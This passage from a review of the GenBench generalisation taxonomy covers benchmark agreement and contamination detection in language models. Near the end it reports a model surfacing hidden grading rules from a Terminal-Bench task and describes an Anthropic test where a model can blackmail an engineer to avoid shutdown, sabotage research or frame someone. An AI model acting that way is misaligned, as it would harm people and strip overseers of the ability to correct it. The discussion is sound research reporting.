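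The search would also miss papers in other categories, such as those on "domain adaptation" or "robustness" that never use the word "generalise", unless the team already knew them. Structural generalisation may also be undercounted because many studies of grammar test whether a model has learned a structure without testing whether it can extend that structure to new cases. These gaps make the order of the less common categories uncertain, though cross-domain tests are probably still the most common.

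The team tried to reduce the problem by inviting researchers to submit missing papers and correct labels on GenBench's website. This helps with individual papers, but it adds work by people who have heard of GenBench, who are probably not typical of the field.

### The GenBench workshops

GenBench held both of its workshops at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. The ACL Anthology's page for *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)* lists proceedings for 2023 and 2024 only.

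| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full papers, main track | 11 | 11 |
| Full papers, benchmarking task | 7 | 2 |
| Extended abstracts | 6 | 9 |

The proceedings include the full papers but not the extended abstracts, which are short reports. The 2023 workshop also had posters for 29 other EMNLP papers on related topics.

In their 2023 call for papers, GenBench's organisers encouraged work on gaps that the review had found, especially tests of large language models whose training data researchers can't control, tests concerned with fairness, and tests in many languages. Some authors responded. The 2023 proceedings include *mSCAN*, a multilingual dataset for compositional generalisation. *The SlayQA benchmark of social reasoning*, from 2024, tests whether models can handle new gender-neutral pronouns. The 2023 prize for the best data went to a study of whether multilingual models give consistent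 answers about facts in different languages.

Some of the other workshop papers on generalisation don't fit the taxonomy well. Three of the 31 full papers have "multimodal" in their titles, so the review would have excluded them. Others have no obvious shift to mark.

One of these, *90% F1 Score in Relational Triple Extraction* (Saini, Pal and colleagues, 2023), concerns programs that extract facts from sentences, such as that Paul Allen founded Microsoft. The best programs scored 90% or more on the usual benchmarks, but those benchmarks contained only sentences with at least one fact to extract. Most sentences in online text may contain none. When the researchers added such sentences, the scores of nine recent models fell by about 10 to 15% on one dataset and 6 to 14% on the other.

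This is a useful warning about trusting a benchmark score. But Saini and colleagues adapted the models to handle the empty sentences before testing them. The scores fell because the task became harder and more realistic, and a GenBench card has no place to record that.

Benchmarks often publish their test questions without the answers, so a developer could train a model on those texts before testing it. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining…*, from the 2024 proceedings, Dubey (2024) compared models trained this way with models trained on other texts from the same collection. Across 25 classification tasks and three language models, he found no evidence that training on the test texts inflated the scores.

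Both sets of texts came from the same distribution and differed only in whether they also appeared in the test. The result is relevant to generalisation, but the card records differences between distributions, so it cannot show the comparison the paper is about.

### The benchmarking task and the planned platform

A taxonomy describes tests but doesn't supply any, so in the preprint Hupkes and colleagues proposed a shared platform where researchers could find important generalisation tests and compare models on a leaderboard. They wanted a large community to control it and expected the selection of tests to change as models improved.

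GenBench meant the 2023 workshop to start this off with a collaborative benchmarking task, modelled on BIG-bench, to which anyone could submit a generalisation test. A submission could be a new dataset, a new way of splitting an old one, or a task to give models in a prompt. Each came with a paper that explained why the test was worthwhile and reported results for a few models. GenBench planned to put the best tests on a "GenBench 1.0 leaderboard" and then run a wider range of models on them.

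For 2024, the GenBench organisers replaced this open invitation with a narrower task. Participants had to take an existing test for large language models and produce a version that differed more from a particular collection of training text. The organisers chose three popular tests: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects; HumanEval, which has programming problems; and SiQA, which asks about everyday social situations. They also named three public collections, C4, RedPajama and Dolma, which participants could search with an online tool.

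Participants were to measure how far the test was from the training text, then use that measure to increase the distance. Each new version needed at least 200 examples. GenBench suggested trying the new versions on models trained on the collection in question, such as T5 for C4 and OLMo for Dolma. This addressed two weaknesses of the card, because participants had to measure the size of the shift and could no longer assume that one existed.

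The task was also demanding, and the 2024 proceedings contain only two full papers from it, down from seven the year before. GenBench had offered to write a joint paper with the participants if it received enough good submissions. That looks difficult with so few, although some of the extended abstracts may also have come from the task.

The shared platform was still an official goal in 2024. In the instructions for that year's task, GenBench promised to add accepted tests to its public code repository but no longer mentioned a leaderboard. A repository is useful to people who already want to run a particular test, but it doesn't motivate developers as a leaderboard does, by giving them a public ranking to top. There is no sign that the GenBench 1.0 leaderboard ever opened.

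### How many papers include a card?

GenBench's figures are counts of papers, not cards, so they don't show how many authors used one. The project asked for cards in the 2024 benchmarking task but didn't clearly require them. One part of the instructions lists the card among the minimum a paper should contain, while another says there are no strict requirements apart from the conference's template, "though we do ask" for a card. Even if every author complied, the task contributed only two full papers to the 13 in that year's proceedings.

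The hate speech study by Züfle and colleagues shows that the card works in a real paper, but it is weak evidence of wider interest because Dankers, one of its three authors, helped create the taxonomy and organise both workshops. A card by researchers with no connection to GenBench, in a paper for a conference that didn't ask for one, would be better evidence.

Such cards are hard to find in papers from 2025 and 2026. Researchers do still cite the taxonomy, as in *FLUKE* (2025), which introduces a framework for testing robustness, and *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), which is about how to evaluate the generality of models. But researchers can cite it without classifying any of their own experiments, for example to support a remark that generalisation has several meanings, so citations are a poor measure of how many cards exist.

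The web form makes a card quick to produce, so effort probably doesn't fully explain the small number of cards. Researchers who fill in a card get little from it directly. It mainly helps readers who want to compare many papers, and only if most papers have one. A conference could solve this problem by requiring cards from everyone, as GenBench tried to do on a small scale. Some researchers may also doubt that generalisation tests are still needed. Hupkes and colleagues mention a deliberately provocative version of this view, that large models have read so much English that most of their practical uses are close to i.i.d. They don't take a side, but they ask researchers who believe this about their own experiments to write it down and explain why.

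The taxonomy's vocabulary hasn't become standard either, even among people who know the project. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo presented a paper on compositional generalisation at the first GenBench workshop, but their 2026 paper uses "structural generalisation" in a different sense from the taxonomy's.

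## Do tests of the same kind of generalisation agree with each other?

The main argument for the GenBench card is that readers can't compare two results until they know what kind of test produced each one. If the kind of test matters, tests of the same kind should usually agree about which models generalise better. Researchers have checked this most thoroughly for compositional generalisation, and those tests mostly disagree.

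### Six approaches on eighteen splits

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compares four datasets in which a model turns English into a formal output. Sun and Hupkes are also two of the taxonomy's twenty authors. Programs generated SCAN and COGS, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery (about US geography) and Spider (about the contents of databases). In GeoQuery and Spider, the model has to turn each question into a database query.

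The four datasets had 18 splits into training and test data in total. Four were random, and the other 14 were meant to test compositional generalisation. Some put the longest examples in the test set, some held out particular sentence patterns, and some made the combinations of words in training and test as different as possible.

Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model on every split. Three were ordinary networks trained from scratch: a Transformer and two versions of the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Two others, T5 and BART, were pretrained. The sixth, Neural-BTG, was designed for compositional tasks.

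They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of models. It is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The accuracies on two of the length splits show how it works:

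| Model | SCAN, length split | GeoQuery, length split |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (reads in one direction) | 15.3% | 18.5% |
| T5 | 14.1% | 41.1% |
| LSTM (reads in both directions) | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| BART | 0.7% | 36.1% |
| Transformer | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Neural-BTG | 0.0% | 20.7% |

Six models make 15 pairs. The two tests put seven pairs in the same order and seven in opposite orders, and one pair ties on SCAN, so tau is 0. Sun and colleagues report a similar value, −0.09, for these two splits. Someone who used SCAN to choose between BART and the first LSTM would pick the LSTM, which gets about half as many of GeoQuery's long questions right as BART does.

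| Pairs compared | Average tau |
|---|---|
| The same split, with different training runs | 0.76 |
| Two splits of human-written data | 0.54 |
| The same dataset, split in different ways | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, split in the same way | 0.32 |
| Two splits of generated data | 0.22 |
| One split of human-written data and one of generated data | 0.19 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |
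| All 153 pairs of splits | 0.22 |

An average agreement of 0.22 means that two splits put about 61% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The highest agreement we can expect is 0.76, because retraining the same models changes their ranking a little. Sun and colleagues counted agreement above 0.7 as high, and only ten of the 153 pairs of splits reached that level. In five of those ten, one of the two splits was random. For example, a random split of GeoQuery had an agreement of 0.84 with a compositional split of Spider.

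### Same data or same idea of compositionality?

Sun and colleagues concluded that the underlying data matter more than the interpretation of compositionality. Splits of the same dataset made in different ways agreed slightly more (0.38) than splits of different datasets made in the same way (0.32). If the tests disagreed because "compositional" covers several abilities, such as handling new combinations of words and handling longer sentences, splits made in the same way should agree even when the data differ.

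The gap between 0.38 and 0.32 is too small to support much. In their list of splits, only 13 pairs share a way of splitting across datasets, and in six of those both splits are random, so they don't test compositional generalisation. The length splits are a cleaner check, because each of the four datasets has one. Agreement between the six pairs of length splits ranges from −0.09 to 0.54 and averages 0.16. The evidence that a shared idea of compositionality does not produce agreement is therefore much clearer than the evidence that shared data do.

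This result is a problem for the type axis, because all 14 compositional splits get the same mark on a GenBench card, but a model that does well on one won't necessarily do well on another. Finer categories, such as a separate box for length, apparently wouldn't help much.

The source axis is more complicated. Sun and colleagues say that two splits share a source when their examples come from the same dataset, whereas the source row of a card records how the shift arose. On that row, the GeoQuery and Spider splits count as partitioned natural data, and the SCAN and COGS splits as fully generated. Pairs of partitioned natural splits agreed much better (0.54) than mixed pairs (0.19), but pairs of fully generated splits agreed only slightly better (0.22).

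Weighted by the number of pairs, those three averages come to 0.26, not the overall figure of 0.22. The two would match if the averages included each split's agreement with itself. Without those self-comparisons, the average for human-written data would be about 0.48, still much higher than the roughly 0.10 for generated data. But part of the agreement between GeoQuery and Spider may come from their shared task, turning questions into database queries.

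Even the choice of words can change a ranking. Sun and colleagues replaced some words in COGS with nonsense strings to check whether pretrained models benefited from having seen the words before. On the original compositional test, T5 scored 82.9% and the Transformer trained from scratch scored 56.1%. With strings that alternate consonants and vowels, T5 fell to 50.0% and the Transformer scored 57.6%. When they also made similar changes to GeoQuery and SCAN, more pairs of splits passed the 0.7 threshold, but average agreement barely changed.

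### How much can six models show?

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, examined over 40 benchmarks and found that measures of agreement are unreliable when researchers compare only a few models. The standard deviation of tau across small sets of models was up to about 0.25, so they recommend comparing at least ten. With six, the differences between neighbouring rows in the table of averages could easily be noise.

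The low overall average is harder to dismiss. Perlitz and colleagues also found that benchmarks agree more when the models differ widely in quality. Sun and colleagues' six approaches differ widely, with accuracies from 2.8% to 82.9% on the compositional test of COGS, but the splits still disagreed.

*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, found much more agreement. It introduced the measure that Sun and colleagues adopted. Liu, Lee and colleagues trained 20 kinds of model, dating from 2016 to 2020, on benchmarks that require finding the answer to a question in a passage. For six benchmarks with human-written questions, tau ranged from 0.69 to 0.94, even though one focuses on arithmetic and another on combining several facts.

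Liu and colleagues found that benchmarks with different names and purposes can rank models in nearly the same way. The exceptions included bAbI, a set of small artificial tasks, which agreed poorly with the human-written benchmarks. But some of the artificial benchmarks made by deleting words from real text agreed well with the human-written ones. The study used ordinary random splits, so it doesn't show that out-of-distribution tests agree.

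### From SCAN to translation

If a better SCAN score reflects a general ability to combine familiar words, changes that raise the score should also help with real text. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, tested this on translation. They started with a Transformer that got 3.4% of the combined "jump" commands right. They added a gate, a learned number that controls how much each word's representation takes from the words around it, and tried three ways of making the network attend more to nearby words.

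| Network | SCAN "jump" accuracy | German to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 3.4% | 34.64 |
| Gate | 17.2% | 34.28 |
| Gate and convolution in place of attention | 25.7% | 33.44 |
| Gate and fixed attention span | 33.6% | 34.32 |
| Gate and learned preference for certain distances | 43.0% | 34.66 |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. All four changes made the network at least five times as accurate on SCAN, but three slightly lowered its BLEU score and the fourth barely changed it. Ranking the five networks on both tests gives a tau of 0.2, close to the average that Sun and colleagues found, though five networks are too few for a reliable estimate.

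Chaabouni and colleagues then tested the one variant that hadn't harmed translation where data were scarce. It beat the plain Transformer by 3.6% to 13.1% in both directions between English and Nepali and between English and Sinhala. These are relative gains on very poor translations, and the largest was a rise from 4.43 to 5.01 BLEU.

They also built a natural-text version of the "jump" experiment from proceedings of the European Parliament. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. In the training data, "response" appeared with only one of the test adjectives, "specific", which follows the noun in French. The test included "new response", where the adjective comes first, and the training data contained "new" with many other nouns. They did this for eight nouns and tested the networks on 659 sentences. The modified network included both the right noun and the right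 adjective 14% more often in relative terms, while its BLEU score rose by only 1.4%.

On a card, the French test and the SCAN test would differ only in the source row, and an improvement on one carried over to the other. The gain disappeared on the ordinary German test, which used no deliberate shift. The agreement between the two tests of the same type is the most encouraging result for the type axis, but it depends on a single modified network, which Chaabouni and colleagues chose partly because it already did well on German. They warn that designing networks only for SCAN can easily produce worse ones for general use.

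### Two datasets with the same marks

The hate speech splits by Züfle and colleagues have the same five marks for both datasets, and the scores of all four models collapsed on both. To check that this didn't depend on one particular split, they repeated the clustering three times and trained each model three times on each split. They also tried representations of several sizes, from 10 numbers per post up to the model's full representation.

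Züfle and colleagues found that a split made from one model's representations was only slightly easier for other models, so researchers can make a split once and use it to compare several models. But the splits were hard only when the representations came from a model already finetuned to detect hate speech, not from the pretrained model alone.

The two datasets gave less consistent evidence about why the models failed. On HateXplain, scores fell further when the test posts shared fewer words with the training posts (a correlation of −0.51) and when they contained more rare words (0.44). On Reddit, neither property was significantly related to the drop. So although scores fell on both tests, which have identical cards, a team that added more varied vocabulary to its training data because of the HateXplain result would have little reason to expect this to help on Reddit.

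In this case, the main result was that whether any of the models worked depended on the kind of test. A ranking would have hidden this. On random splits of the Reddit data, the four models scored within a point of each other, so there was almost nothing to rank.

### Rankings of large language models

Researchers now usually test large language models by prompting them with public benchmarks, without training them on each dataset. The most extensive recent study of whether such benchmarks agree is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 of safety concepts such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, removed eight that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, and compared the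 rankings on the other 48.

They expected benchmarks to agree strongly when they tested the same concept and less when they tested different ones, but neither expectation held consistently. Safety benchmarks of the same concept often agreed only weakly, and some pairs for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks did agree, but a reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark.

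For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also checked whether one ability score per model predicted its right and wrong answers to individual questions as well as separate scores for each benchmark did. Separate scores added almost nothing for pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. They helped most for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), which do measure different things, since a model that does well on one tends to do badly on the other.

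They then tested whether the format of a benchmark matters more than the concept it measures, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a given answer exactly, and free answers graded by another language model. In a regression predicting how well two benchmarks agree from both properties, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they only distinguished grading by a language model from everything else, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. Similarly, in the benchmarks for bias, a model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another.

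This resembles what Sun and colleagues found for compositional tests, but the study is much larger and uses newer models. The results also held separately for the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 later ones. These benchmarks weren't designed as out-of-distribution tests, so the study is only indirect evidence about generalisation. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement needn't mean a benchmark is bad, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that aren't correlated.

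*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a smaller study by Zaman and colleagues that comes closer to a test of generalisation, because it measured how often the same six models manipulate people in six different environments. The models' rankings were almost unrelated across environments, with an average correlation of 0.055, and Zaman and colleagues concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. The individual correlations are unreliable because there were only six models.

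*Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement among 15 benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. Each benchmark's average tau with the others in its group was between 0.52 and 0.79. But the 11 models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and nearly any benchmark will rank a very large model above a very small one. A test of emotional intelligence had an average tau of 0.75 with the rest of its group, which tested academic knowledge and instruction following. High agreement across models of such different sizes is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing.

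### Is there one general factor?

Some researchers would say that the kind of test matters little for ranking models, because good models are good at nearly everything. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single number per person, the general factor, explains much of the variation in their scores. Language models show the same pattern more strongly.

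*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor explained 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of tests on people. If these results are right, someone who wants the best model could ignore the evaluation cards and compare average scores.

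A strong general factor is compatible with tests that disagree about the models a user is actually choosing between. Suppose two small and two large models take two tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model A | 30 | 35 |
| Small model B | 34 | 31 |
| Large model C | 80 | 85 |
| Large model D | 84 | 81 |

The correlation between the tests is 0.99, and one factor explains over 99% of the variation. That factor mostly reflects that large models beat small ones, which a buyer probably knows already. But the tests rank the small models differently, and the large models too, so tau is only 0.33.

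*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in factor analyses of benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that treats size separately from abilities fitted the scores better than the usual factor analysis, and predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than a method based on a few overall components. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models, even when they rank a wide range of models similarly.

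The mix of questions can also affect how models compare. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew repeated sets of 1,000 questions with different proportions of each subject. The overall shape of the leaderboard could stay the same while particular pairs of models swapped order and a different model became the best choice. In GenBench's terms, such a change is a covariate shift, and two sets of questions that differ only in this way could easily have the same card.

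The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models specialised in long reasoning. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

A general factor also describes only how models rank against each other. Someone who wants to know whether a hate speech detector will work on posts unlike its training data gains little from learning that it is slightly better than another detector if both fail.

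### Have cards improved comparison?

The evidence supports using the cards, but matching marks don't make two results comparable. Readers need to know how a test differs from the training data, because a random split and a deliberately difficult one can give opposite impressions of the same model. For compositional tests, however, the data, the task and even the choice of words could change the ranking while most or all of the marks stayed the same. For the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues studied, the scoring method also mattered. To compare two results, readers therefore need at least the names of the datasets and the scoring rule in addition to the cards.

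No study appears to have tested the cards themselves. Sun and colleagues compared tests within one box of the type axis and between two boxes of the source axis, but didn't examine whether tests agree more when they share more marks on their cards. No one seems to have tested whether readers given the cards judge more accurately than readers given only the papers whether two results conflict.

Researchers could run the first kind of study with the method that Desai and colleagues used for score formats. They would fill in a card for each of several dozen generalisation tests, run at least ten models of similar strength on all of them, and check how well each shared mark predicts agreement between tests after accounting for shared datasets, tasks and scoring rules. If the marks didn't help predict agreement, the card could still describe what researchers had tested, but it would be a poor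 guide to which results to group together.

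## What can a card say about a model whose training data is unknown?

Researchers would first need accurate cards to test whether matching cards predict matching results, and the shift type row is hard to fill in for many current models. To mark a shift as covariate, label or full, researchers have to compare the test data with the model's training data. They can't do this if they prompt the model directly and its developer keeps the training data secret. Often they can only mark the shift as "assumed", which means that nobody has checked the difference.

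Researchers can get around this problem by finetuning the model on a second dataset that they know well, as McCoy and colleagues did with MNLI. Hupkes and colleagues point out that without finetuning, the only shift left to study is between the whole pretraining collection and the test data.

They think the growing use of assumed shifts is a mistake because readers can't tell what such results show. Suppose a model answers 80% of a test correctly. If its developers trained it on the same questions, it may have memorised the answers. If they trained it on thousands of similar questions, the test is close to an i.i.d. test. Unless the questions differ from the training data, the score doesn't show that the model can handle something new.

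Anna Rogers, an invited speaker at the first GenBench workshop in 2023, went further. She argued that nobody had shown that language models generalise beyond their training data, meaning that they can do things without explicit training, and that researchers did not yet have a method for showing it. Researchers have since found several ways to replace the assumption with evidence, though each answers only part of the question.

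### Searching the training text

Some developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for contamination, the presence of test material in the data. Reading through trillions of words for every test question would take far too long, so search tools build an index beforehand. Infini-gram, from 2024, sorts all the positions in a text alphabetically by the words that follow them. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can find them in a few steps. The index takes up about six times as much space as the text. What's In My Big Data, a tool led by Yanai Elazar, uses a commercial search engine instead and needs about twice as much space as the text.

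In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text, using a compressed structure that biologists use to search genomes. They indexed 46 terabytes of text from two public collections for training language models and three recent batches of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They then checked 24 well-known benchmarks against this text. They cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at every word, and counted how many pieces occurred anywhere in the text. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% did and "clean" if fewer than 20% did. Twelve of the benchmarks had more than trivial contamination, and SQuAD had the most, at up to 40%.

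The SQuAD figure probably overstates the problem. For benchmarks in which the model reads a passage before answering, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the collection includes the article. The evidence is stronger for benchmarks without passages, because most of the contaminated questions appeared together with their correct answers. Even these matches affect a model's score only if its developers trained on the web pages where they were found.

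*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from the model's answer. It works on the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. The tool finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also occur in that data, keeps the rarest, and shows the documents that contain them. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about four and a half seconds. When OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the tool found one step of its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the training data.

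Many textbooks contain that calculation, so the match doesn't show that OLMo had seen the contest problem. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer. The tool also finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. The tool traced short snippets well, but did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match.

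Finding no test questions in the training data is also not evidence of a shift. If researchers wrote 1,000 new film reviews in the same style as the training reviews, no search would find them, and the test would still be close to i.i.d. A search can rule out recall of particular questions, but researchers must also show that the questions differ in kind from the training data before marking "covariate". For a closed model, only the developer can run the search.

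### Getting a model to recite the test

Researchers can sometimes detect contamination without seeing any training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models continued with other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. A question counted as leaked only if the model exactly reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

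ERNIE-5.5-Flash, a model from Baidu, recited 96% of HumanEval's programming problems, including a typo, "examble", in one of them. The researchers then recalculated the models' scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
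| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when recited questions earn no credit. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions, and its score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only the other 19.9% could earn credit, and ERNIE got about 86% of those right, so either it can solve such problems or it had memorised more of them than it recited.

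These results can rule out "assumed" in the shift type row but can't confirm it. For ERNIE and HumanEval, "assumed" would be wrong, because nearly all the test was in the training data. But a model that doesn't recite a test may still have seen it, and developers of closed models rarely let outsiders use the base model.

A variant of the method works on finished models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a guessing test, in which a model must fill in a missing part of a multiple-choice question that it couldn't work out from the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. But they sometimes guessed correctly on the new questions too, probably because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove contamination.

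### Changing the test and measuring the drop

If a model has memorised a test, it should do worse on a new version of equal difficulty. Two 2024 tests based on GSM8K made this idea popular. GSM1k contains new problems in the same style, and GSM-Symbolic consists of templates made from existing problems, with names and numbers that can be changed.

Changing the names in a test can remove the suspicion that a model has memorised it. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced all the names and concepts in ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, changing "animal" to "angel", for example. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the new version under most conditions, and its score for ordinary prompts rose from 89.7% to 99.3%. Falcon3 10B, a much smaller model, did significantly worse.

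MaxxBench, from 2026, applies the idea to software engineering. It takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and changes what the program has to do or the code that the model starts with. Some changes are as small as requiring file names in lower case. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
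| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

A drop like this can have at least three causes. The models may have seen the original tasks. Their developers may have trained them on similar tasks without using the test itself, which *Benchleaking* calls benchmaxxing. The changed tasks may also be harder. To rule out this last explanation, researchers would need results from a model or group of people known never to have seen the originals.

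DeepSWE shows how easily difficulty and contamination can be confused. When it came out in May 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of its tasks, although it had scored 39% on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat (2026) took this as a sign that some models had been doing too well on easier and possibly contaminated tests. But GPT-5.5, the best model at the time, solved only 70% of the DeepSWE tasks, so the tasks may equally have been too hard for Haiku.

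A GenBench card records how the test data differs from the training data. When the training data is unknown, a drop in score from the original test to a new version doesn't replace that comparison, because it only compares the two tests. A large drop suggests that the original was closer to the training data than the new version. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the model may be familiar with both versions or with neither.

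### Questions newer than the model

Developers usually state a training cut-off, the date after which they collected no more text. A model can't have memorised a question written after that date.

*AlgoBench* (2026) gives results for GPT-4o on programming problems from different years, in original and altered versions. The scores for the altered versions can be calculated from the reported gaps.

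| | Problems from 2020 | Problems from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Altered version | 44.2% | 40.7% |
| Gap | 38.2 points | 23.1 points |

GPT-4o did much worse on the newer originals but only slightly worse on their altered versions, which suggests that the newer problems were less familiar to the model rather than much harder. *AlgoBench* treats the whole gap between original and altered scores as a measure of how much memorisation can add to a score. But OpenAI gives October 2023 as GPT-4o's training cut-off, and if this holds for the version tested, the model can't have memorised the problems from 2024. The 23.1-point gap for that year must then have another cause, most likely that the alterations make problems harder. Subtracting it from the 38.2-point gap for 2020 would leave about 15 points as the effect of memorisation on the 2020 problems.

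Time-stamped questions go out of date as soon as developers train a newer model. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that contamination cannot be undone and that the risk grows as a benchmark gets older. Researchers can keep replacing the questions. They can also keep them private, as *M-GATE* does for its multilingual test, but then outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the results.

Questions written after a model's training cut-off can also resemble its training data. School mathematics problems written this year look much like last year's, so they may be nearly i.i.d. for the model. If a question concerns facts that have changed since the cut-off, such as who holds an office, the same input has a new correct answer. GenBench calls this a label shift, and a model that gives the old answer hasn't failed to generalise in any useful sense.

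### Problems nobody had solved

The strongest guarantee against recall is to test a model on a problem that was unsolved when it was trained. Willison (2026) quoted a person who believed they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, while working with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude's training data almost certainly contained many statements of the hypothesis and more than a century of partial results, but it could not have contained a proof.

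A correct proof found in this way would be a good answer to the doubt Rogers raised in 2023, at least if generalising beyond the training data means producing something that wasn't in it. But it has weaknesses as a generalisation test. A person took part, so the result isn't the model's alone. People announce the problems a model helped to solve but seldom those on which it made no progress, so we can't calculate a success rate. Once someone publishes a correct proof, the problem also can't be reused, because later models will train on that proof.

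The card would still be nearly as hard to fill in. A proof's absence from the training data doesn't show how far its methods are from those in the mathematical literature. If the proof mainly combines known techniques in a new way, "compositional" is the closest generalisation type, but a reader would need to study the proof to decide whether it does. The locus would be pretrain–test, and the shift type would still be assumed.

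### More stages than the card has boxes

The locus row allows for at most two stages of model building before the test, pretraining and training. The largest OLMo 2 model was trained on 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data, then 34 billion of "mid-training" data, then 1.6 billion of post-training data. The post-training data comes in three kinds: example answers to instructions (instruction tuning), pairs of answers with one marked as better, and tasks that a program can check, where training rewards correct answers. With the test data, that makes six datasets, and a shift could occur between any two of them, which gives 15 possible pairs.

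Someone who prompts this model on a new test would have to mark the card either pretrain–test, because they didn't train the model themselves, or finetune train–test, because its developers did. Neither mark shows which of the five sets of training data the test differs from. A set's size doesn't show whether it matters, since the AIME calculation turned up in the post-training data, which is less than 0.04% of the total.

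Reinforcement learning, the third kind of post-training, is also hard to classify in the shift type row. The definitions of covariate and label shift compare the correct outputs for the same input in training and test, but reinforcement learning data contains tasks and a rule for rewarding answers, often without any correct output. Researchers can still ask whether the reward and the test would favour the same answer, but this is a different comparison.

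Contamination can enter at these later stages too. *Benchleaking* describes a task from Terminal-Bench, a test of how well models work on a computer's command line, in which the model has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave ranges for all four voices. The instructions contained no ranges, but the hidden grading rules contained the same ones. Choirs have conventional ranges, so the model could have guessed them. However, an automatic judge found that the model had mentioned hidden rules in nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. The researchers see this as a sign that test content had reached the post-training data, though they consider it weaker evidence than the recitation by base models.

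### Does trained conduct carry over?

Developers now also use post-training to shape how a model behaves, and they need to know whether good conduct in training carries over to situations they didn't include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, with access to the training data. Their test places the model in fictional dilemmas where it works on its own towards a goal and could reach it by acting unethically. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in the others it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

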